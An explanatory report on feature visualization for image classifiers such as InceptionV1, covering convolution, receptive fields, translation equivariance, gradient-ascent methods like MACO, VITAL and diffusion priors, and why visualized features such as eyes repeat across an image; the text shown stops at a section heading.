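# Feature Visualization of Neurons in Image Classifiers, and Why the Same Features Recur Across the Image

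## What are the neurons of an image classifier, and what does each one see?

Feature visualization is a technique for finding what the parts of a neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a program adjusts an image, step by step, until that part responds strongly. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take a photograph and output a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "lemon" or "streetcar".

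In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made pictures of this kind for thousands of detectors inside one classifier. One picture in the appendix, labelled "Dog eyes", is covered in eyes but shows no dog. The program was working on a single detector, but the network runs that detector at every position of the image, and the program raised all of those responses together.

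The classifier is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the competition used 1,000 of its classes, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. A detector for dog eyes would clearly help a network tell such animals apart.

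InceptionV1 is small and old by today's standards, but researchers kept using it partly because its neurons are easy to interpret. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. A network chosen for this reason may not be typical of image classifiers.

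### Convolution, ReLU and pooling

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. InceptionV1 takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers. The basic operation on them is convolution. The network takes a small patch of the image, multiplies each number in it by a weight, and adds up the products. Then it moves to the next patch and repeats the calculation with the same weights. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) describes this as a small patch of weights sliding over the whole image, and points out that it builds in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere.

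A small example shows how a weighted sum can detect an edge. The input is a patch of a greyscale image, three pixels wide and three high, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. If the patch is black except for a white right column, the sum is 3. If the patch is one even shade of grey, the left and right columns cancel and the sum is 0. If only the left column is white, the sum is −3. These weights therefore detect vertical edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right. In a real network, training sets the weights by changing them all little by little until the network labels its training photographs well.

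After every convolution, InceptionV1 applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The edge detector's 3 stays 3, and its −3 becomes 0. The resulting number is called the activation. Without a nonlinear step like ReLU between them, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to one bigger convolution, so stacking them would gain very little.

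Pooling makes the grid coarser. Between its groups of layers, InceptionV1 uses max pooling, which takes the largest activation in each three-by-three neighbourhood and moves two cells at a time. This step size is called the stride, and a stride of 2 halves the grid in each direction. The output shows that an edge was present somewhere in the neighbourhood, but no longer exactly where. The first convolution also has a stride of 2, and together with four rounds of pooling it reduces the grid from 224 cells across to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7.

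### A layer as a block of numbers

Running one detector at every position gives one grid of activations. A layer runs many detectors on the same input, so it produces many grids. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the stacked grids as a three-dimensional block. Two of its axes are the horizontal and vertical position in the image, and the third is the channel, which identifies the detector that produced each activation.

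For example, the layer mixed4d, about two thirds of the way up InceptionV1, produces a 14 by 14 by 528 block of activations for the standard input. That is 196 positions and 528 channels, or 103,488 activations for a single photograph.

Each of those numbers is the activation of one neuron, which is one channel's detector at one position. *Feature Visualization* writes a neuron as layer[x, y, z], where x and y give the position and z gives the channel. A whole channel, written layer[:, :, z], has 196 numbers, which together make a rough map of where in the photograph that detector responded. The 528 numbers at a single position, one from each channel, form that position's activation vector, which holds everything mixed4d registered about that place in the image.

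The neurons in a channel sit at different positions but share the same trained weights. Each layer with a name like mixed4d combines several operations that run side by side. Szegedy and colleagues ran convolutions over patches of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 cells, added a pooling branch, and stacked all the outputs. (A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position and ignores the neighbouring positions.) In mixed4d, the 3×3 convolutions supply 288 of the 528 channels. Each of these 288 channels takes its input from a patch of nine cells, 144 channels deep, so it has 9 × 144 = 1,296 weights. The network uses the same 1,296 weights at all 196 positions, which is called weight sharing.

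The literature uses the word "neuron" in two ways. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses it for a single cell of the block, as this report does. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes each neuron as being evaluated hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch, so there the word must mean the whole channel. The two senses give very different counts, since the nine "mixed" layers of InceptionV1 have 5,488 channels in total, while mixed4d alone has almost nineteen times that many neurons in the single-cell sense. The word "unit" is also ambiguous, because the textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses it for neurons, channels, entire layers and class scores.

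### How much of the image reaches one neuron

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the input image that can affect its activation. For a neuron in the first layer, this is the patch its weights are applied to. A neuron in the second layer takes input from several neighboring first-layer neurons, so its receptive field covers all of their patches, and fields continue to widen in later layers.

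*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for the width of a neuron's receptive field. The width starts at 1 pixel, and each layer adds (k − 1) × S pixels, where k is the width of the layer's patch and S is the product of the strides of all the layers before it.

In InceptionV1, the first convolution is 7 pixels wide, so its receptive field is also 7 pixels wide. It has a stride of 2, so the 3-wide pooling after it adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, bringing the field to 11. Neighbouring cells are now 4 pixels apart, so a 3×3 convolution and the next pooling each add 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, bringing the field to 27. In mixed3a, cells are 8 pixels apart and the widest convolution spans five of them, which adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels, for a total of 59. Fields differ even within this layer, because its 1×1 channels add nothing and stay at 27 pixels.

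By the same arithmetic, the widest path to mixed4d gives a field 363 pixels across, which is wider than the image. Where a field extends past the edge, the network fills the gap with padding, usually zeros. In principle, then, every pixel can affect a neuron in the middle of the mixed4d grid.

In practice, most pixels in a neuron's theoretical receptive field hardly affect it. Pixels near the centre can influence the neuron by many more routes than pixels at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls away from the centre in a Gaussian curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect. So it still makes sense to say that a mixed4d neuron has a location in the image, 16 pixels from its neighbour's.

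### From edges to objects

Wider receptive fields can take in larger things, and the pictures change accordingly. The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues' published design, the field widths from the formula, and the descriptions of the "mixed" layers from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

| Layer | Block of activations | Widest receptive field, in pixels | What the pictures mostly show |
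|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 7 | Edges, contrasts of colour |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 × 256 | 59 | Textures |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 × 480 | 91 | More complex textures, still local |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 × 512 | 171 | Patterns and some parts of objects, such as dog eyes |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 × 528 | 363 | Dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 × 1,024 | 715 | Collages that make little sense to people |

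Classifiers are usually described as detecting edges first, then textures and patterns, then parts, and finally whole objects. Each layer builds on the one below. Early in the network, for example, detectors of short curves feed into detectors of small circles, which help form eye detectors. People's impressions of optimized pictures suggest this order, and *Learned Features* reports the same order from Network Dissection, a method that compares the activations of channels with photographs in which people have marked colours, textures, parts and objects pixel by pixel.

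Individual layers are more mixed than the summary suggests. Some detectors in mixed3b already respond to eyes and, crudely, to very small heads. Mixed4e, much higher up, still has texture detectors, though for more complex textures such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. The pictures are easiest to interpret in the middle of the network, where most of the famous ones come from. From mixed4d on, the appendix includes channels that respond to several unrelated things, and by mixed5b the channels no longer seem to match ideas that people have words for.

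### Equivariance and invariance

If a dog's eye moves 16 pixels to the right in the photograph, the strong response of the "Dog eyes" channel in mixed4a should move one cell to the right, because one cell in that layer corresponds to 16 pixels. This is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the activations by the corresponding amount. More generally, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines a function f as equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set, so that transforming the input x and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. For a convolutional network, g is a shift, x is the image and f(x) is the block of activations. The paper notes that this ignores complications such as pooling and stride.

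Translation invariance is a different property, f(g·x) = f(x), which means that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. The final label should be invariant, since a husky is a husky whether it is on the left or the right of the photograph. Invariance would be a poor property for mixed4a, because its activations would then carry no information about where the eye is.

People often confuse translation invariance with translation equivariance, because both loosely mean that the network treats all places alike, and both involve convolution. Szegedy and colleagues write that assuming translation invariance means building the network from convolutions, but convolutions provide equivariance. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, partly blame this confusion for the common belief that the architecture of these networks is enough to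 make them recognize an object wherever it appears. They also note that pooling and stride can break exact equivariance, so most modern convolutional networks are neither perfectly invariant nor perfectly equivariant.

Equivariance and invariance are easy to confuse partly because they are linked. As *CNNs and Equivariance* explains, a network can turn an equivariant block into an invariant output by averaging each channel over all positions, because the average is the same wherever the high numbers are in the grid. InceptionV1 does this just before its final scores, averaging over the 7 by 7 grid of mixed5b.

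### The gradient with respect to the input

Making a picture for a neuron also requires the gradient of its activation with respect to the input image. The gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the image, and each number is the rate at which the activation changes as that value increases. A computer can calculate the whole list in one backward pass through the network. If a program then slightly raises the values whose numbers are positive and lowers those whose numbers are negative, the neuron responds a little more strongly to the new image.

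## How does optimization produce a picture of what a neuron responds to?

### Gradient ascent on an image

Feature visualization is nearly the same procedure as training a network, except that the program changes the image instead of the weights. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, compares the method to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that edges at certain angles made the cell fire. Hubel and Wiesel had to guess which images to try, but with an artificial network, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the image to increase the neuron's response.

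The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Make a starting image out of random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and compute the objective, which is the number the program should increase, such as one neuron's activation.
4. Run the network backwards to get the gradient of the objective with respect to every value in the image.
5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image and return to step 3. Stop after a fixed number of steps, or when the activation reaches a chosen level.

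Each step is x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t), where x(t) is the image after t steps, a is the activation and ε is the step size. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method in 2009 as "activation maximization", a name many papers still use.

For example, a neuron with two inputs might compute 3x₁ − 4x₂, with no ReLU. Doubling the image doubles the activation, so no image maximizes the activation unless the image's size is limited. If its length, √(x₁² + x₂²), can be at most 1, optimization has a maximum to find. The activation is the dot product of the image with the weights (3, −4), which is largest for a given image length when the two vectors point in the same direction. The weights have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the maximizing image is (3, −4)/5 = (0.6, −0.8), and its activation is 3 × 0.6 − 4 × (−0.8) = 5.

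Gradient ascent approaches the image that most activates the neuron in small steps. The gradient here is (3, −4) everywhere. From a starting image of (0.1, 0.1), where the activation is −0.1, a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.4, −0.3) and an activation of 2.4. The next step leads to (0.7, −0.7) and an activation of 4.9. A third would lead to (1.0, −1.1), which exceeds the maximum length of 1, so the program scales it down to that length. The result is roughly (0.67, −0.74), with an activation of 4.98, and further steps approach (0.6, −0.8).

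For a linear neuron, the picture shows the weights. But for a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, the gradient changes from image to image, because the image determines which connections ReLU and pooling leave active, and gradient ascent can end at many different images.

### Choosing the objective

The same procedure works for any single number that a program can compute from the network. Below, a[x, y, z] is the activation of the neuron layer[x, y, z], and s[k] is the network's raw score, or logit, for class k.

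| Objective | Quantity that the program increases | What the picture concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | a[x, y, z] | One detector at one position |
| Channel | Mean of a[x, y, z] over all positions | One detector, wherever it responds |
| Layer | Sum of a[x, y, z]² over all positions and channels | Whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class logit | s[k] | Evidence for class k |
| Class probability | exp(s[k]) / Σⱼ exp(s[j]) | Class k as against the others |
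| Direction | v · a[x, y], where v has one weight per channel | A weighted combination of channels |

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective, which rewards the feature at every position and so tends to fill the image with copies of it. DeepDream uses the layer objective.

Direction objectives vary. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides the dot product by the length of the activation vector, so an image cannot score well merely by making every channel respond strongly. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adds up the activations of a selected set of neurons, which is equivalent to using a direction with a weight of 1 for those neurons and 0 for the rest.

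Researchers disagree about whether to picture a class by maximizing its logit, the raw score, or its probability. *Feature Visualization* reports that logits gave better-looking images. The usual explanation is that optimization can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes, though the article adds that probabilities may simply be harder to optimize. Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in the probability. An image optimized only for the "hartebeest" score will probably also raise the score for "impala", a similar antelope, possibly by even more, and then it does not show what is particular to hartebeests. I think the logit is better for finding what counts as evidence for a class, and the probability for finding what separates it from similar classes.

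### Why plain ascent gives noise

On a real classifier, the five steps usually produce an image full of fine, meaningless texture. Nguyen and colleagues show one for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early classifier AlexNet. The network labels the image a bell pepper, though it looks like static to a person. *Feature Visualization* reports that some of what the neuron detects emerges if the ascent runs for long enough, but noise dominates even when the step size is tuned.

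The noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning that the values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Strides and pooling account for part of it. InceptionV1's first convolution is 7 pixels wide with a stride of 2, so pixels away from the borders alternate along each axis between lying in four patches and lying in three. In two dimensions, one pixel may lie in 16 patches while its diagonal neighbour lies in 9. The gradient at a pixel sums the contributions from all of its patches, so it tends to carry a checkerboard pattern even when nothing in the weights resembles one. Max pooling adds to this because only the largest activation in each neighbourhood receives any gradient. The ascent adds these patterns to the image thousands of times. The article presents strides and pooling as an important part of the cause and says the full explanation is unknown.

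The same ascent produces adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a network's answer, when it starts from a photograph instead of from noise. Nguyen and colleagues mention a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a change too small to matter to a person. A linear neuron with 150,528 inputs, as in InceptionV1, and weights with an average size of 0.01 shows how small changes can have a large effect. Changing every input by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the activation by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) cites work that attributes the abundance of unnatural images with extreme activations to this kind of locally linear behaviour. Visualizations of networks that resist adversarial examples also contain less noise,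 according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023).

The calculation is correct, since the noisy images do make the neuron respond, but we learn little from them about how it responds to photographs. Nearly all later work on the method has therefore looked for ways to keep the image closer to something a person can recognize.

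### Penalties and random transformations

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective and maximize a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures some undesirable property of the image and λ sets the penalty's weight. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues penalized large pixel values and got slightly recognizable pictures of ImageNet classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi then penalized total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is high for noisy images.

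Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with a cleaning operation after each step. They multiplied the whole image by a number slightly below 1 to keep pixel values small. They also blurred the image a little to suppress high frequencies, but only every few steps because blurring is slow. They combined four such operations and searched at random for good settings. On a network close to AlexNet, the combination gave more recognizable pictures than earlier methods had. But blurring also removes edges, which are high-frequency detail that a neuron may detect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its strong edges, reduces this problem somewhat.

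Random transformations favor patterns that still activate the neuron when the image changes slightly, without penalizing fine detail itself. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly at random, then computes the gradient for the transformed version. In effect, it maximizes the average activation over many small transformations of the image. A pattern that activates the neuron only because certain pixels line up with the network's stride will stop doing so after a shift of one pixel, while an eye shifted by one pixel still looks like an eye. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced these random shifts, known as jitter, in 2015. *Feature Visualization* found that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a method that restrains high frequencies.

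All of these methods work on local texture. Nguyen and colleagues note that a picture for "bell pepper" may still contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. The picture alone doesn't show whether the network learned only the shiny green skin, or learned the whole shape but it was easier for the optimizer to add more skin.

### Image generators

A learned prior is a constraint, learned from data, that favors plausible images. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues implemented one with a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers, the code, into an image. They took the part of CaffeNet that converts an image into 4,096 activations and trained the generator, G, to rebuild the image from those activations. They also added a second training signal that rewarded realistic output.

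To picture a neuron, the program searches for a code h instead of pixels. It maximizes a(G(h)) − R(h), where R(h) keeps the code within a normal range. The gradient flows back through the classifier and then through the generator to the code. One change to the code alters many pixels together, so the picture stays coherent. In the survey's side-by-side comparison of seven methods, the generator's pictures have the most natural colours and overall shapes. Nguyen and colleagues, who include the generator method's inventors, acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

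The pictures also closely resemble the nine real images that activate each neuron most strongly. A follow-up increased the variety by adding random noise at every step and using a learned model of which codes are realistic. Each step also moves the image towards the chosen class or neuron and towards realistic images in general. The balance between these two movements determines how much of the picture comes from the classifier and how much from the prior.

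### Optimizing in a color-decorrelated Fourier basis

The method in *Feature Visualization* grew out of Mordvintsev's 2016 finding that pictures improved greatly when he evened out the frequencies in the gradient but not in the image itself. The article describes this as a choice of parameterization, the set of numbers that the optimizer changes and the program uses to compute the image.

A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Each wave has a coefficient z, which the program multiplies by a fixed scale w that is large for broad waves and small for fine ones. The program then adds up the waves to get the image x = F⁻¹(w · z), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The optimizer changes z instead of changing the pixels directly.

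Every image is still available and has the same activation, but the direction of steepest ascent changes. "Steepest" means the greatest rise for a given distance moved, and distance in z differs from distance in x. If the program moves z along its gradient, each wave in the image moves by its ordinary gradient multiplied by w². One factor of w comes from computing the gradient for z, and the other from converting z back into an image.

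The two-input neuron's inputs can represent two neighbouring pixels. A two-pixel image has one broad wave, in which both pixels rise together, and one fine wave, in which one rises as the other falls. The gradient (3, −4) is almost entirely fine wave, with components of 4.95 for the fine wave and −0.71 for the broad one. If w is 1 for the broad wave and 0.1 for the fine one, the fine component shrinks by a factor of 100, and the step in pixels points along (−0.465, −0.535). Both pixels darken by similar amounts, but the activation still rises because the second pixel's weight is negative and larger in magnitude, and that pixel darkens slightly more. The best image of length 1 is still (0.6, −0.8), but the ascent starts in a very different direction. If the rule were instead that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, the steepest direction would be (1, −1), which is pure fine wave.

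A neuron in a deep network has a great many peaks, whereas a linear neuron has only one. The starting direction affects which peak the ascent moves toward. The program also stops after a few thousand steps, usually before reaching any peak, so the picture shows only what has formed by then. In the scaled Fourier basis, broad shapes form early and fine noise forms late.

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new basis matters more for how fast the ascent goes or for where it ends up. Ordinary ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that the new basis mainly saves time. But the new basis also reduces high frequencies when no other remedy is used, which suggests that it affects the endpoint too.

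The choice of waves and scales comes from the statistics of photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and this relation is much the same everywhere in an image. When the relation is the same everywhere, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated, and scaling them gives every frequency equal energy. Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured this correlation in the training photographs and used the Cholesky decomposition, a matrix method, to find three new colour axes that vary independently. A step along one of these axes changes red, green and blue together in proportions typical of photographs.

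### The full 2017 recipe

Unless it notes otherwise, *Feature Visualization* made its images with 2,560 steps in the color-decorrelated Fourier basis. The optimizer was Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each parameter separately, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program applied these operations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
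2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Jitter it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

Neighbouring cells in the mixed4 layers are 16 pixels apart, so the first jitter can move the image by a whole cell. Fine patterns that depend on a particular alignment with the grid are therefore unlikely to build up.

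Versions of this recipe are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) pads, jitters, scales, rotates and crops the image in the same way and adds penalties on total variation and large pixel values. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimizes Fourier coefficients and penalizes bright pixels to keep the background dark. Both apply the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a layer's activations with a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

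### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

The 2017 method often fails on newer classifiers. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 outputs of a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. On average, the pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess with older networks such as VGG, and no number of random transformations removed it on modern ones.

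Their alternative is MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization. A Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which sets the position of its crests. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and lets the optimizer change only the phases, so high frequencies cannot grow to dominate the image. The researchers justify the choice with experiments on human vision in which phase mattered more than magnitude for recognizing objects. MACO also needs only 256 steps and two transformations, which add random noise to the image and crop it to a region that averages about a quarter of it.

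Fel and colleagues tested 500 class pictures from each of three networks. They ran the pictures from one network, ResNetV2, through six other classifiers, which assigned the intended class to 82 to 97 percent of the MACO pictures and 20 to 64 percent of the 2017-style ones. MACO's pictures were also closer to real photographs of the class by two distance measures, although on one of them the gap for ResNetV2 was small (312.7 against 318.2, where lower means closer).

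They then ran a test with people and kept the data from 174 participants. Each question showed two copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part, and people had to choose the copy that would activate a given class output more. Some people saw MACO pictures for that output, some saw 2017-style pictures, and some saw none. Compared with no pictures, MACO multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5. A version that faded out the less important areas of each picture doubled the odds. The 2017-style pictures did not help significantly. The test covered only class outputs, such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", so it doesn't show how well either method works for neurons in the middle of a network.

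A further experiment removed MACO's components one at a time. Without the cropping and the noise, the pictures' class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures became less similar to real photographs.

### VITAL: matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the picture to match the distribution of activations that reference images produce inside the network, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. The reference images are 50 random photographs of a class or, for an inner neuron, the patches of photographs that activate it most.

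Suppose a channel has four positions and the references typically give it activations of 0, 0, 1 and 8, in ascending order. The picture being optimized gives 5, 0, 7 and 6. The program matches the values by rank, so it pushes the 7 up towards 8, the 6 down towards 1 and the 5 down towards 0, leaving one strong response instead of three. The comparison therefore penalizes repeated features, unless they also repeat in real images. Matching by rank ignores where in the image each response lies, which may be one reason why scenes with a complex layout, such as an ambulance, come out badly.

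For inner neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron under study. The weights come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from a neuron and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. A channel for grass may be active in every photograph of a bird, but it gets little weight if the neuron responds only to beaks.

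Görgün and colleagues made pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then labeled the pictures using both ResNet50, the classifier the pictures came from, and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The comparison also includes DeepInversion, an earlier method for picturing classes.

| Method | ResNet50 gives the right class | CLIP gives the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
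| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | | 69.1% |

CLIP's labels for the VITAL pictures are nearly as accurate as its labels for photographs. The older methods' low scores are somewhat suspect, though. Fel and colleagues found that *other* classifiers recognized at least 82 percent of MACO's pictures of ResNetV2 classes, whereas here ResNet50 itself recognized under 30 percent. The networks and image sizes differed, and MACO's score in this comparison fell to 2 percent at a higher resolution, so the results clearly depend heavily on settings. The "Fourier" method here also used MACO's settings instead of the 2017 recipe. On 90 inner neurons, the Fourier and MACO pictures produced less activation than the 50 most activating photographs, which is strange for methods that maximize activation.

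In one study, 58 people rated how well pictures fitted a class name or a set of reference patches, and also described pictures in their own words. VITAL got far more high ratings than the other methods, and people's descriptions of its pictures came closer to the true class. In another study, 42 people answered questions based on the protocol that Fel and colleagues used. For nine inner neurons, they were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the Fourier method. These scores are hard to interpret because the study has no score for people who saw no pictures. In a pilot for the MACO study, with an easier choice of hidden regions, people who saw no pictures got 83 percent right.

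### Diffusion models as priors

More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that leads such a model to produce images that strongly activate the neuron. Its images score 0.94 out of 1 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.37 for the method of Yosinski and colleagues, but that score does not measure how accurately an image shows what the network responds to.

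Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to prompts because many features are hard to describe well in words. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses the feature's activation to steer the diffusion model. At each step it estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that estimate, and adjusts the image to increase that activation. It aims to draw images with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(β · s(x)), where p(x) is the diffusion model's probability for image x, s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the steering. If 1 percent of ordinary images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0, then with β = 1 the strongly activating images make up about 60 percent of the new distribution. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution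 of ordinary images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, so the results do not apply directly to the neurons of a classifier. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92 and an earlier prompt-based method 1.95. Two AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. These features have no known correct labels, so the ratings measure how clear a meaning is, not whether it is correct. EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than the methods that optimize an image directly.

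### Does optimization separate causes from correlates?

Instead of optimizing an image, a researcher could search a dataset for the photographs that activate a neuron most. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization works better because it separates what causes a response from what accompanies the cause. If the top photographs all show birds on branches, the researcher can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch. An optimizer that starts from noise should add a branch only if branches raise the activation.

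Some evidence suggests that optimized pictures can reveal features missing from the images that activate a channel most. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine top images contain dog faces and no flowers. When they showed the network a scene with a flowered blanket, the channel responded to the flowers too, and flower-like shapes were partly visible in its optimized pictures.

*Probing the Probes* visualizes directions that researchers had fitted to concepts such as "boat" and "horse", and some of the pictures contain water or grass. This background appeared more for directions fitted with an ordinary classifier than for those fitted with segmentation, which marks out the object itself. Water only correlates with boats in the world, but when a direction encodes this correlation, water causes part of the response. Optimization can reveal this, but it does not remove the water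 to leave a picture of the boat alone.

There is also evidence against the claim. One optimized picture in *Feature Visualization* itself, for a channel in mixed4a, shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the channel responds to the top of a dog's head. More varied optimized pictures and photographs, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour, suggested that it responds to fur texture instead. The eyes in the first picture were misleading, and checking the correction required photographs.

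The argument is also strongest for optimization without any remedies, where only the network shapes the result, but that result is mostly noise. The noise does cause the response, yet it almost never occurs in photographs, so it cannot explain the neuron's ordinary behaviour. Every remedy adds assumptions about natural images, which can bring the correlations back. Photographs can also provide evidence about causes. If we cover the branch and run the image through the network again, we can see whether the activation falls. The claim therefore holds only in part. Optimization can find causes that a handful of photographs would miss, but a feature's presence in a finished picture does not prove that it drives the neuron.

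### What a strong prior costs

Even a simple penalty acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximizing s(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)), where the second factor is the prior. The assumption behind a smoothness penalty is that images are smooth, and the one behind MACO is that every frequency has its usual strength. Fel and colleagues concede that a picture may have to depart from those strengths to reveal a spurious feature that the network relies on.

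Learned priors assume much more. A generator or diffusion model that has learned how dogs look can draw a complete dog for a neuron that responds only to fur, and *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the problem by steering a diffusion model with both a feature's activation and a fixed text prompt. As the prompt's influence grew, the pictures became qualitatively different, even though the researchers kept the activation nearly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7.

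VITAL has no generator, but its reference images serve a similar purpose. When Görgün and colleagues chose these images at random rather than by class or activation, the resulting pictures lost coherence. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture made without the relevance weights shows a whole mushroom, while the one made with them shows only the cap and the colour of the spore print, the parts that matter to the network's decision. The whole mushroom is easier to recognize, but its stem comes from the reference photographs.

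## Why does the same feature, such as an eye, appear all over the picture?

Weight sharing and the channel objective together cause the repetition, and neither is enough alone. Weight sharing gives every position in a layer the same detector, and the channel objective rewards all of those positions at once.

The repetition depends on both the shared weights and the channel objective. If each position had its own weights, maximizing the channel would still fill the image, but possibly with a different feature at each position. If the program maximized only one neuron, an eye on the far side of the image would add nothing to the objective.

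### Deriving translation equivariance

The derivation is shortest in one dimension. Let x[i] be the value of pixel i. The detector has weights w[j], where j counts from the centre of its patch (−1, 0 and 1 for a patch three pixels wide), and a constant b. Convolution and ReLU give

c[i] = b + Σⱼ w[j] · x[i + j]

a[i] = max(0, c[i])

Now shift the image d pixels to the right. The new image is x′[i] = x[i − d], so its convolution is

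c′[i] = b + Σⱼ w[j] · x[i − d + j] = c[i − d]

ReLU works on each number separately, so a′[i] = max(0, c[i − d]) = a[i − d]. The new activations are the old ones moved d places to the right.

The second step works only because w has no index for position. If each position had its own weights, c′[i] would use the weights of position i and c[i − d] those of position i − d, so the results would generally differ. Olah and colleagues write the same condition for two dimensions, where the weight between two connected neurons stays the same if both move by the same amount.

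A stack of layers is equivariant to shifts if each layer is. Let T be the shift, and let f₁ and f₂ be two layers, each a convolution with a ReLU. Then f₂(f₁(Tx)) = f₂(T f₁(x)) = T f₂(f₁(x)). The first equality holds because f₁ is equivariant, and the second because f₂ is. The second layer sums over many input channels, but they all shift together, so the sum shifts with them. The argument extends to any number of layers, although image edges, pooling and stride make it inexact in a real network.

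All the neurons in a channel therefore respond most strongly to the same pattern, each at its own position. If an image maximizes the neuron at one position, the same image shifted by d maximizes the neuron d places further along.

### A spot detector on nine pixels

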